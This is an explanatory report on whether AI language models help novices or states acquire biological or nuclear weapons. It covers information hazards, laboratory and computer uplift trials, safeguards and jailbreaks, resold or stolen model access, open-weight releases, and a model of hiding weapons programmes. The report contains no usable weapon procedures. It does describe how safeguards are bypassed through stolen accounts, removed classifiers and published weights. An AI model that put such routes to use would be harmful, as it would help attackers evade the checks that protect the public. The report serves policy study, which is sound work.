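# The spread of biological and nuclear weapons information through AI models, and the limits of safeguards

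## What is dangerous information, and what does AI change?

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train them on vast collections of writing, including scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions among researchers, so the models learn a good deal of biology and physics. A small part of that knowledge could help somebody make a biological or nuclear weapon. A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin that an attacker releases on purpose, and a nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei.

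In 2025 this worry began to change how companies release AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how several large developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices (people without specialist training or laboratory experience) develop biological weapons. The companies added these protections as a precaution, as nobody had shown that the models could give such help.

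### What a weapon takes

Building a biological or nuclear weapon takes materials and practised skill as well as information. Much of that skill is what specialists call tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing.

The scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon is the right kind of uranium or plutonium. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even with perfect knowledge, only a state, or something much like one, could build such a weapon. In biology, they wrote, information was increasingly a greater security concern than materials. Part of the reason is that synthetic DNA has become cheaper and ordinary laboratory equipment easier to get, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes. Know-how remains scarce, and some of it is tacit, meaning that it isn't written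 down. Experts disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security, while other experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hinder novices.

The danger of a fact depends on who learns it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same biological information can be hazardous if a hostile state has it but harmless if a lone terrorist has it and no means of using it.

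### When public facts become sensitive

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a third-year physics student at Princeton, used public sources to write a paper on the design of a crude atomic bomb. He had read the argument of Ted Taylor, a nuclear weapon designer, that the only real barrier between terrorists and a bomb was the material. Phillips was by his own account an average student or worse, and he wanted to show that even he could design a bomb, to persuade the government to guard its plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him but told him he would supply nothing classified.

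Dyson gave the paper an A and then took it out of circulation. He later wrote that the sketch was far too rough for it to make sense to ask whether the bomb would explode. He was frightened by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had gathered the information.

Newspapers made Phillips a minor celebrity, known as the "A-Bomb Kid". Someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, Phillips went to the FBI, and two US senators raised the matter on the Senate floor. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, recalls that the public finally understood that no nuclear secrets were left, as Einstein and Oppenheimer had said in the 1940s. The teacher who had given the paper top marks withdrew it, and the government never seized it. Time magazine exaggerated the story, reporting that the federal government had classified the paper and that Pakistani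 agents had tried to kidnap Phillips.

The paper was weak proof that anyone can build a bomb, since nobody tested the design and Phillips had no plutonium. But Dyson's reaction makes sense on a narrower reading, because finding the relevant facts among the irrelevant ones and organizing them takes work, and publishing the result saves the next person that work.

Officials had faced the same problem thirty years earlier. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania compiled a book from published literature in 1946 to show that scientific secrecy was futile. None of them had worked on the wartime bomb project. They sent the book to the War Department for comment. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, disliked one chapter but advised the department to neither approve nor object, because telling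 the physicists which sentences to cut would give secrets away. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, still wanted the chapter removed. One of his officials explained that potential enemies should have to "work out for themselves" what it contained. William Parsons, the officer in charge of the weapon on the flight to Hiroshima, later read the chapter and called the physicists' method "a most effective and unfair form of spying".

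That same year Congress created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons information that US law treats as secret from the moment it is created. But no law removes the problem Wellerstein describes, that any attempt to censor a fact also draws attention to it.

### Information hazards

Most writers on dangerous information now use the term "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He set aside false information, though it can also do harm.

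Three of Bostrom's subtypes matter here. A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable rival who learns only that a bomb is possible has reason to try building one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones does part of that search for him. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. Japan started developing biological weapons because it took their international renunciation in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought them useful. Al-Qaeda began its biological programme after noticing how much American officials worried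 about bioterrorism.

The defence that information is "already on the internet" is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out non-specialists. It holds better for specialists, who gain little power from a fact they all know. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, others may as well share what is easy to discover, because those misusers already have it or will soon find it. But if the likely misusers are many and unskilled, even an easy discovery can be beyond most of them without help.

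Publication also cannot be undone. The 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release a technical hazard "irretrievably". It deliberately omits citations to hazards that were already public because, it argues, each repetition makes the details a little easier to find.

The case against keeping more of this information secret is mostly that biological knowledge is dual use, meaning the same findings serve protection or medicine and also weapons. Lewis and colleagues see no clear boundary around a set of facts that are useful only for harm. Secrecy also keeps information from defenders and can slow the response to an emergency. Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", thinks that in many cases the best response to one is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge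 are so large. He also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### What a language model adds

Someone learning a difficult technical subject from a library has to find the right books, understand their vocabulary, notice where they contradict each other and work out what they omit. A search engine makes sources faster to find but does little to help with the other steps, and a web page can't respond when a reader gets stuck.

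A language model can do much of that remaining work. It gathers facts scattered across many documents, explains them at whatever level the user asks for, and answers follow-up questions. Anthropic calls this the potential to act as "a true assistant" and contrasts it with an internet full of misleading and contradictory material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that models lower the expertise barrier by combining public information and tailoring advice to a particular purpose, and that some can now help over audio and video as a person works.

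In 2018 Lewis and colleagues listed technical jargon as one source of some protection against the misuse of hazardous information, since professionals read it easily and outsiders do not. They warned that this protection might not last as the scientific literature became more accessible. AI models have weakened it by restating specialist papers in plain language for anyone who asks. On request, they will also do the selecting and arranging that alarmed Dyson, at least where the developer has not taken steps to prevent it.

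Researchers measure how much a model helps in practice by its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. They estimate uplift by giving two groups the same task and giving only one group the model. A model that repeats an alarming encyclopedia entry provides no uplift, because people can already find the entry without it. A model that scores well on a biology exam might provide a lot of uplift or hardly any, depending on whether knowledge was what the person lacked.

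### How the information can spread

People who would misuse information can get it from AI models in three ways. A company's model answers a question it should have refused, someone resells or steals access to such a model, or a developer releases a similarly capable model for anyone to download.

Most people use hosted models, which run on computers belonging to the developer or a partner. The company can monitor what users do and cut off their access. It can also add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are part of the model, as when developers train it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, especially classifiers, which are programs that read requests or answers and flag or block dangerous ones. Developers increasingly combine several safeguards, so that if one misses a dangerous request, another may stop it.

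Safeguards can fail by letting harmful answers through or by blocking legitimate requests. A jailbreak is any input that makes a model give answers its safeguards were meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Safeguards block legitimate requests when information is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A doctor and an attacker may ask the same question about how an infection spreads, and a rule strict enough to stop the attacker will also turn away the doctor. Some companies therefore offer trusted access, giving restricted capabilities only to users or institutions whose identity and purpose they have checked.

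Identity checks are less effective when people can buy access to someone else's account, and a market for such access exists. In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant warned that criminals were hijacking companies' access to language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day, and that the victims included banks, retailers and transport firms on several continents. *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* (Claessens, 2026) reports that thieves sell access to the most expensive models at a steep discount while the robbed companies pay for the use. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to leading American models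 to customers in China.

Buyers in this trade get cheap computing and forbidden products, which are still far from a weapon. The safeguards stay on when an account is stolen, because the model still runs on the company's machines and classifiers still check what goes in and out. But the company no longer knows who is asking. If it bans the account, the victim loses access and the buyer can move to another account.

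Theft of the model itself would be worse. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Anyone who copied them could run the model without any of the company's protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed public cases of this as of December 2025, but it is doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

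Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them without having to steal them. Researchers with little money can study such a model, a small firm can adapt it to a neglected language, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. But users can also remove its safeguards, and no company sees what they ask. The release can't be undone either. Websites that host the files can delete them, which stops casual users, but copies remain on private machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that current rules are not equipped for such releases, and finds no common standard among developers or governments for when an advanced model should be released this way.

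How much an open release matters depends partly on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the general lag in ability at less than a year. One way to shorten the lag is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires many answers, so it gives some buyers of resold access a reason to want them in bulk.

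Timing also affects how people judge each release. Many ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. This is sensible because it keeps them from blaming a new model for information that any library already offers. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each can then look acceptable because it adds only a little to the one before, while the total risk keeps rising and none of the increase can be undone.

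## Do language models help novices with dangerous biology?

How much language models help novices with biology depends heavily on how researchers measure it. On written questions, novices with a model do several times better than novices without one. In the one large laboratory trial, however, access to a model made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

### From attack plans to virology exams

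Two controlled trials published in January 2024 found that language models helped only a little. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The two sets of plans showed no statistically significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 trained biologists and 50 students. GPT-4, its leading model at the time, raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

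By 2025 the same kind of exercise gave a clearer result. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use its model Claude with the safeguards removed, while others had only the internet. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes that would make the whole attempt fail. But the experts couldn't tell from the written plans whether participants could carry them out.

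Models were also overtaking specialists on exams. The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for a recent model.

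In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. According to an essay by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, companies could cite such scores as evidence that a model was not dangerous while models did worse than experts, but once models did better, the scores could no longer show whether a model would help an attacker.

### The Active Site trial

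*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Earlier trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited the volunteers, who came to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from the biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial does not cause disease. The organizers supplied the materials and told participants what to achieve, but not how.

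All participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organizers blocked AI tools on their devices. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a poor result could not be due to classifiers blocking answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

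The team had registered its main measure in advance, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Only nine people finished, far too few to show whether models helped or hindered novices. People with models were about a fifth less likely to finish than people without them (4/77 against 5/76, a ratio of 0.79), but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If just two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the models would have appeared to help.

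Hong and colleagues therefore report no significant difference. If the models were useless, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time, so the data give no reason to reject the idea that they were useless. The data also give little reason to accept it, because the trial had a poor chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but fewer did. With success that rare, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

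The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They devised this analysis after the fact, which is a reason to trust it less than the main measure, but several alternative versions gave similar overall figures.

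The team also split the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group succeeded. On one task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. One significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence by itself. Taken with the others, it suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices start and get further, but rarely helped them finish.

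Most experts had expected models to help more than they did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%, but still overestimated how much models would help. After learning the result, the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made epidemic.

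The trial is an imperfect guide to what a real attacker could do. It was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. But it was also harder in some ways, because participants, unlike an attacker, couldn't ask another person for help, study the subject in the evenings or continue after the eight weeks.

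### Why novices did so much better on a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that experts had taken.

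The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, which most novices don't have. The experts got 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so novices who took longer had an advantage in the comparison. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

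The difference between the two studies is also unlikely to be due to chance. The range for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the range for computer-based tasks begins at 2.63. This comparison is rough, because the first range is for task completion and the second is for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not have better models either, since both studies relied mostly on the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

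Part of the gap arises because many people succeeded without a model. On a task where 55.3% did so, perfect success with a model would raise the rate only 1.8-fold, so a fourfold effect was impossible. But this doesn't explain the gap on the core sequence, which hardly anyone finished, leaving plenty of room to improve.

A more likely explanation is that a few steps stayed hard with or without a model. If models had made every laboratory step somewhat easier, the effect on completion should have been larger than the effect on any one step, because small improvements multiply over a long procedure. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of the time. Hong and colleagues did not find this larger effect. Their records show that on a task that required exact technical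 details, the models often got them wrong. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right materials no more often.

A trained biologist might have caught those errors, which is one explanation Hong and colleagues offer for the gap between exams and laboratory work. Experts write exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. The novice may never ask the expert's question, even if the model could answer it perfectly.

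Some of what novices lacked is also easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think less of the models' help, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

Inexperience with the models probably also played a part. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were missing some of the help the models could give. But practice may not fully solve this, because on the one laboratory task where Hong and colleagues could check, heavier users of the models succeeded no more often than lighter users.

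Several of these obstacles could shrink without novices becoming any more skilled. Novices who can't spot a model's errors are harmed less if it makes fewer of them, and good questions from a model can draw out facts they wouldn't think to mention. The laboratory trial therefore measured one generation of models, used by people who were mostly new to using them this way. One of the people who ran the trial calls the result a "snapshot" in METR's essay.

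### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trial is less reassuring if tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, as Brent and McKelvey think it is in a December 2025 RAND paper. They draw up a list of what makes a technical project succeed, based on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and on past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They argue that a language model can put every item on the list into words. They also held long dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

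The argument's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. A novice needs accurate instructions to succeed, but the dialogues do not show that a novice could follow them. The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. He was also working with chemicals, and living material can fail in ways that chemicals don't. The Active Site trial directly tested part of the claim. Its participants had newer models than Brent and McKelvey used, a working laboratory and all the materials, but 73 of 77 did not complete the core tasks.

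People who regard hands-on skill as a strong barrier can point to that figure. OpenAI also works on the hypothesis that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. In April 2026 Anthropic warned of a large gap between even a perfect written plan for a demanding procedure and its execution.

But some of the laboratory evidence supports Brent and McKelvey. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, eight people tried basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without a model. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the tasks were easy and the group was tiny. Similarly, at Active Site, more than half of the internet-only group completed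 a task thought to depend on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Five people with no AI and almost no experience completed all the core tasks in eight weeks.

Part of the disagreement arises because "tacit knowledge" refers to two things. Anthropic describes it as including both skills that are hard to verbalize, such as reading subtle visual cues, and received wisdom that no one has written into the instructions. A model can supply much of the received wisdom if people have discussed it somewhere or it can be inferred from what they have written. OpenAI tests this with 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions whose answers are supposed to be known only to people who have done the work or know someone who has. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, answered 63% correctly but refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%, compared with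 80% for the experts' most common answers. The true figure is between 63% and 90%, which is high for knowledge that computers are supposed to lack.

A person still has to practise manual skills. Models can shorten the practice by explaining what went wrong, and videos already show what a correct result looks like. So tacit knowledge seems to be an obstacle that slows most novices and stops many, but a poor main protection. It protects least against people with plenty of time, a case the trial did not test.

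### What is known about newer models

The models in the Active Site trial are now long out of date. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Most of the public evidence about newer models and biology comes from their developers' system cards. One exception is an uplift trial of Beam, an open-weight model made by Reflection.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It bases this on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra passed OpenAI's bar on three of them, counting refusals as correct answers. It scored 56% on the virology exam, where the bar is 31%, a score that only about one in five experts reaches. On questions about faulty laboratory instructions it scored 41%, below the 54% bar that OpenAI set using the results of 19 scientists with doctorates.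 OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. It calls the classification precautionary and says further laboratory trials might change it.

In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026, Anthropic similarly writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses its threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. It applies the safeguards for that threshold anyway. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology exam, against 0.22 for the experts. Anthropic's strongest models had scored 0.57 in April and 0.56 in June, so the exam no longer separates one generation from the next.

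The human tests in the same card are more informative about novices, even though the participants were not complete beginners. Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows to design a harmful agent with the model's help. The model contributed a lot, but graders rated the plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. The fellows found they had to use their own expertise to get useful answers. Across all its testers, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. This is close to what Hong and colleagues inferred from the laboratory, and suggests that more than a year of progress had not removed the problem.

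These are companies' judgements about their own products, based on small groups of testers. A company has a commercial interest in finding its model safe to sell, but it also has reasons to err towards caution, since a mistake could be disastrous.

Repeating the laboratory trial would help a good deal. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of people with access to models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those are small increases, but the same forecasters had been badly wrong about the first trial. METR's essay proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster exams that companies run in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology exam. People who can run a trial well are scarcer than money, as this one took a team of four more than a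 year.

Slow trials are tolerable for hosted models, because a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. Tightening them doesn't help once somebody has published the model's weights.

### Help for trained scientists

Most of this research concerns novices, because they are numerous and have the most to learn. Trained biologists are fewer, but a model might help them more because they already have hands-on skill and can recognize a wrong answer. OpenAI's 2024 trial offers weak evidence for this, as biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though neither result was statistically significant.

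Anthropic has published the most detailed recent trial. In April 2026 it gave biologists with doctorates, none of them weapons specialists, 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult task based on published science. Six used only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used the newer Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic found that plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. The best plan had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete plan. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0, about the same as the biologists who used it.

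The groups were small, and the figures are noisy. In an earlier trial, participants using an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures. That was fewer than the group using its successor, possibly because the earlier participants had four days instead of three. The uplift over the internet looks real, but the ranking of the models is less certain.

In June 2026 Anthropic tested whether a model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. To avoid a harmful task, it asked teams to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists had relevant specialist knowledge and three were generalists. With Claude Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic reports that the teams did in 16 hours what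 expert graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though Anthropic found that the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. With so few teams, one talented participant could change the ranking. But both rounds suggest that a capable biologist with a model can now do respectable planning work well outside their own field.

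People using models have done less well on harmful tasks. In June, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, tried to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic reported no comparison group limited to the internet, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the teams' progress came from the model. Specialists who tested the company's models during 2026 typically gave them the middle grade on a five-point scale, meaning that the models save an expert meaningful time. They also complained that the models tend to propose elaborate designs rather than simple ones that would work.

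Anthropic has also changed what it counts as dangerous help for experts. In April its threshold covered any model that could significantly help a team with expert backing create new kinds of weapon. The company admitted that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June the threshold covered only models that could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this, but wrote that it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic restricted the model's biology abilities anyway, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for a later version, lists that version as available only to vetted organizations.

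All of these trials ended with a written plan, but there are signs that models can also improve laboratory work itself. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made one common laboratory method 79 times as efficient. This is a large gain for legitimate research, but it does not measure uplift.

An uplift trial with scientists in the laboratory would be much harder to run than the Active Site trial. Novices are easy to recruit, and researchers can check whether they have completed a standard task. Expert teams are scarce and busy, and METR points out that success is difficult to define when the work is new. A realistic trial would also require scientists to do research that might be dangerous, and it would need much closer supervision.

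## Could language models help anyone get a nuclear weapon?

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. No language model can supply it, and producing it takes large plants that are hard to hide.

The science of nuclear weapons is also old. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this point in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He writes that Manhattan Project scientists understood before the first nuclear test in July 1945 that there was no essential secret they could keep to stop the bomb from spreading. Parts of the engineering were difficult, but a determined country could work them out. Governments have therefore put most of their effort into controlling nuclear material. The International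 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, tracks the nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons and checks that none has gone missing.

The help a model could give depends on who is using it. A government can build plants and hire physicists, but it has to avoid discovery for years. A terrorist group can't realistically produce fissile material and would have to steal it.

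### What a state might gain

Many governments that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know the whole process of producing nuclear material but have no nuclear weapons. These countries have little to learn from AI models, and whether they build a bomb depends mostly on how secure they feel. A less advanced country might gain more, since a model could stand in for some of the engineers it lacks.

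Such a country would still risk being detected while it produced fissile material. Inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on this stage because it requires large installations and leaves traces. Turning the material into a weapon can happen in small laboratories, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it. A model that helped only with weapon design would therefore help with the stage that is already hardest to observe.

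Allison and Herzog think AI could help with more than design. They expect models to substitute for scarce expertise in producing material, and to combine with new manufacturing methods so that a secret programme needs fewer large, visible facilities. They also discuss a more optimistic view, from a researcher named Montgomery, that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often did in the past. They reply that earlier technologies were specialized hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is on sale everywhere and most states already have people who know how to use it.

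Laboratory evidence from biology suggests that this answer is hasty. Novices in the Active Site trial rarely finished their tasks even with leading models, and running an industrial plant in secret is much harder than those tasks.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the countries that already have nuclear weapons to gain the most from AI. In another essay in the Federation's report, he argues that AI can speed up weapon design only where there is plenty of data on how weapons perform. The United States has the most, from decades of testing and simulation, and Russia, Britain and France have some. Without such data, he writes, AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread. China may be an exception, in his view. It has money and computers but far fewer test results, and could advance quickly if it obtained the data or resumed full-scale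 testing. Long is writing about design, while Allison and Herzog worry at least as much about production and concealment, so both views could be right.

### What a terrorist group might gain

Specialists disagree about whether a group without a state behind it could build a nuclear bomb. Lewis and colleagues thought that even perfect knowledge would not be enough. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) are less sure in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organization. They think such a group probably could not build a modern weapon but might be able to make a crude device from information that is already public. On either view, access to nuclear material is the main limit.

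A model might save such a group the work of collecting and sorting public information, but this helps only if the group has nuclear material or a realistic way to get it. Guards, locks and accurate inventories therefore protect against both well-informed and badly informed groups.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, reached much the same conclusion. During 2025, the Forum and the Vienna Center held workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck, ahead of hazardous knowledge. It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing what models know. The experts were most concerned about theft of material that could go into a weapon and about sabotage that releases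 a large amount of radiation.

Case Lackner and Kara report that experts expected AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones, mainly because models can gather and combine large amounts of public information. Civilian nuclear operators have long published a lot about their plants so that the public can judge their safety. That openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them one by one. Case Lackner and Kara want governments to reconsider the balance between openness and security. However, some of the experts doubted how much the newest models add, since older software could also sift large amounts of data.

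Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the people who protect nuclear sites will have to do most of the work of reducing the risk. AI companies can't foresee every way someone might misuse a model against every kind of facility, and users can disable the safeguards on open-weight models. This conclusion suits the AI companies, whose industry body paid for the workshops. The Vienna Center's report and the Forum's update also come from the same discussions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. Still, Panda, as well as Lewis and colleagues, put the same weight on nuclear material, and they took no part in the project.

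The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable in February 2026 with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes. They mostly discussed the use of AI in commanding existing nuclear weapons, and disagreed about whether AI would make the nuclear world safer. They did agree that the two fields understand each other poorly. Policymakers often know too little about models to write precise rules, and AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there. Case Lackner and Kara found the same gap between AI developers and the people who guard nuclear sites, and recommend regular informal meetings to close it.

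### A model of hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog are the only one of these groups of specialists to put numbers on the problem. They built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help a country hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. The central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index, which is the ability to evade detection minus the ability to detect:

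RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is evasion, D is detection and t is time in years. When the index is positive, a secret programme is more likely than not to stay hidden. Allison and Herzog start evasion at 20 points and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30. These points express a common judgement that detection is well ahead at present, and are not direct measurements.

Evasion then follows an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first and levelling off at 120 points, because even excellent design software can't remove the need for material. Allison and Herzog model three growth rates. Evasion doubles about every 36 months in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI", and every seven months in "Transformative AI", a rate they take from the growth of some AI capabilities. Detection improves in steps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis, such as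 the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. It gains five points in year three and four more in year seven. An alternative version includes a large investment in detection, which adds 32 points over six years.

The model converts the index into a chance of detection of at least 10%. It also assumes that countries start one secret programme every twenty years on average. In some versions, that rate rises up to fourfold once evasion is far enough ahead of detection to tempt more governments. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

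| Scenario | Attempts at a fixed rate | Attempts increase as evasion pulls ahead | Attempts increase, with large investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

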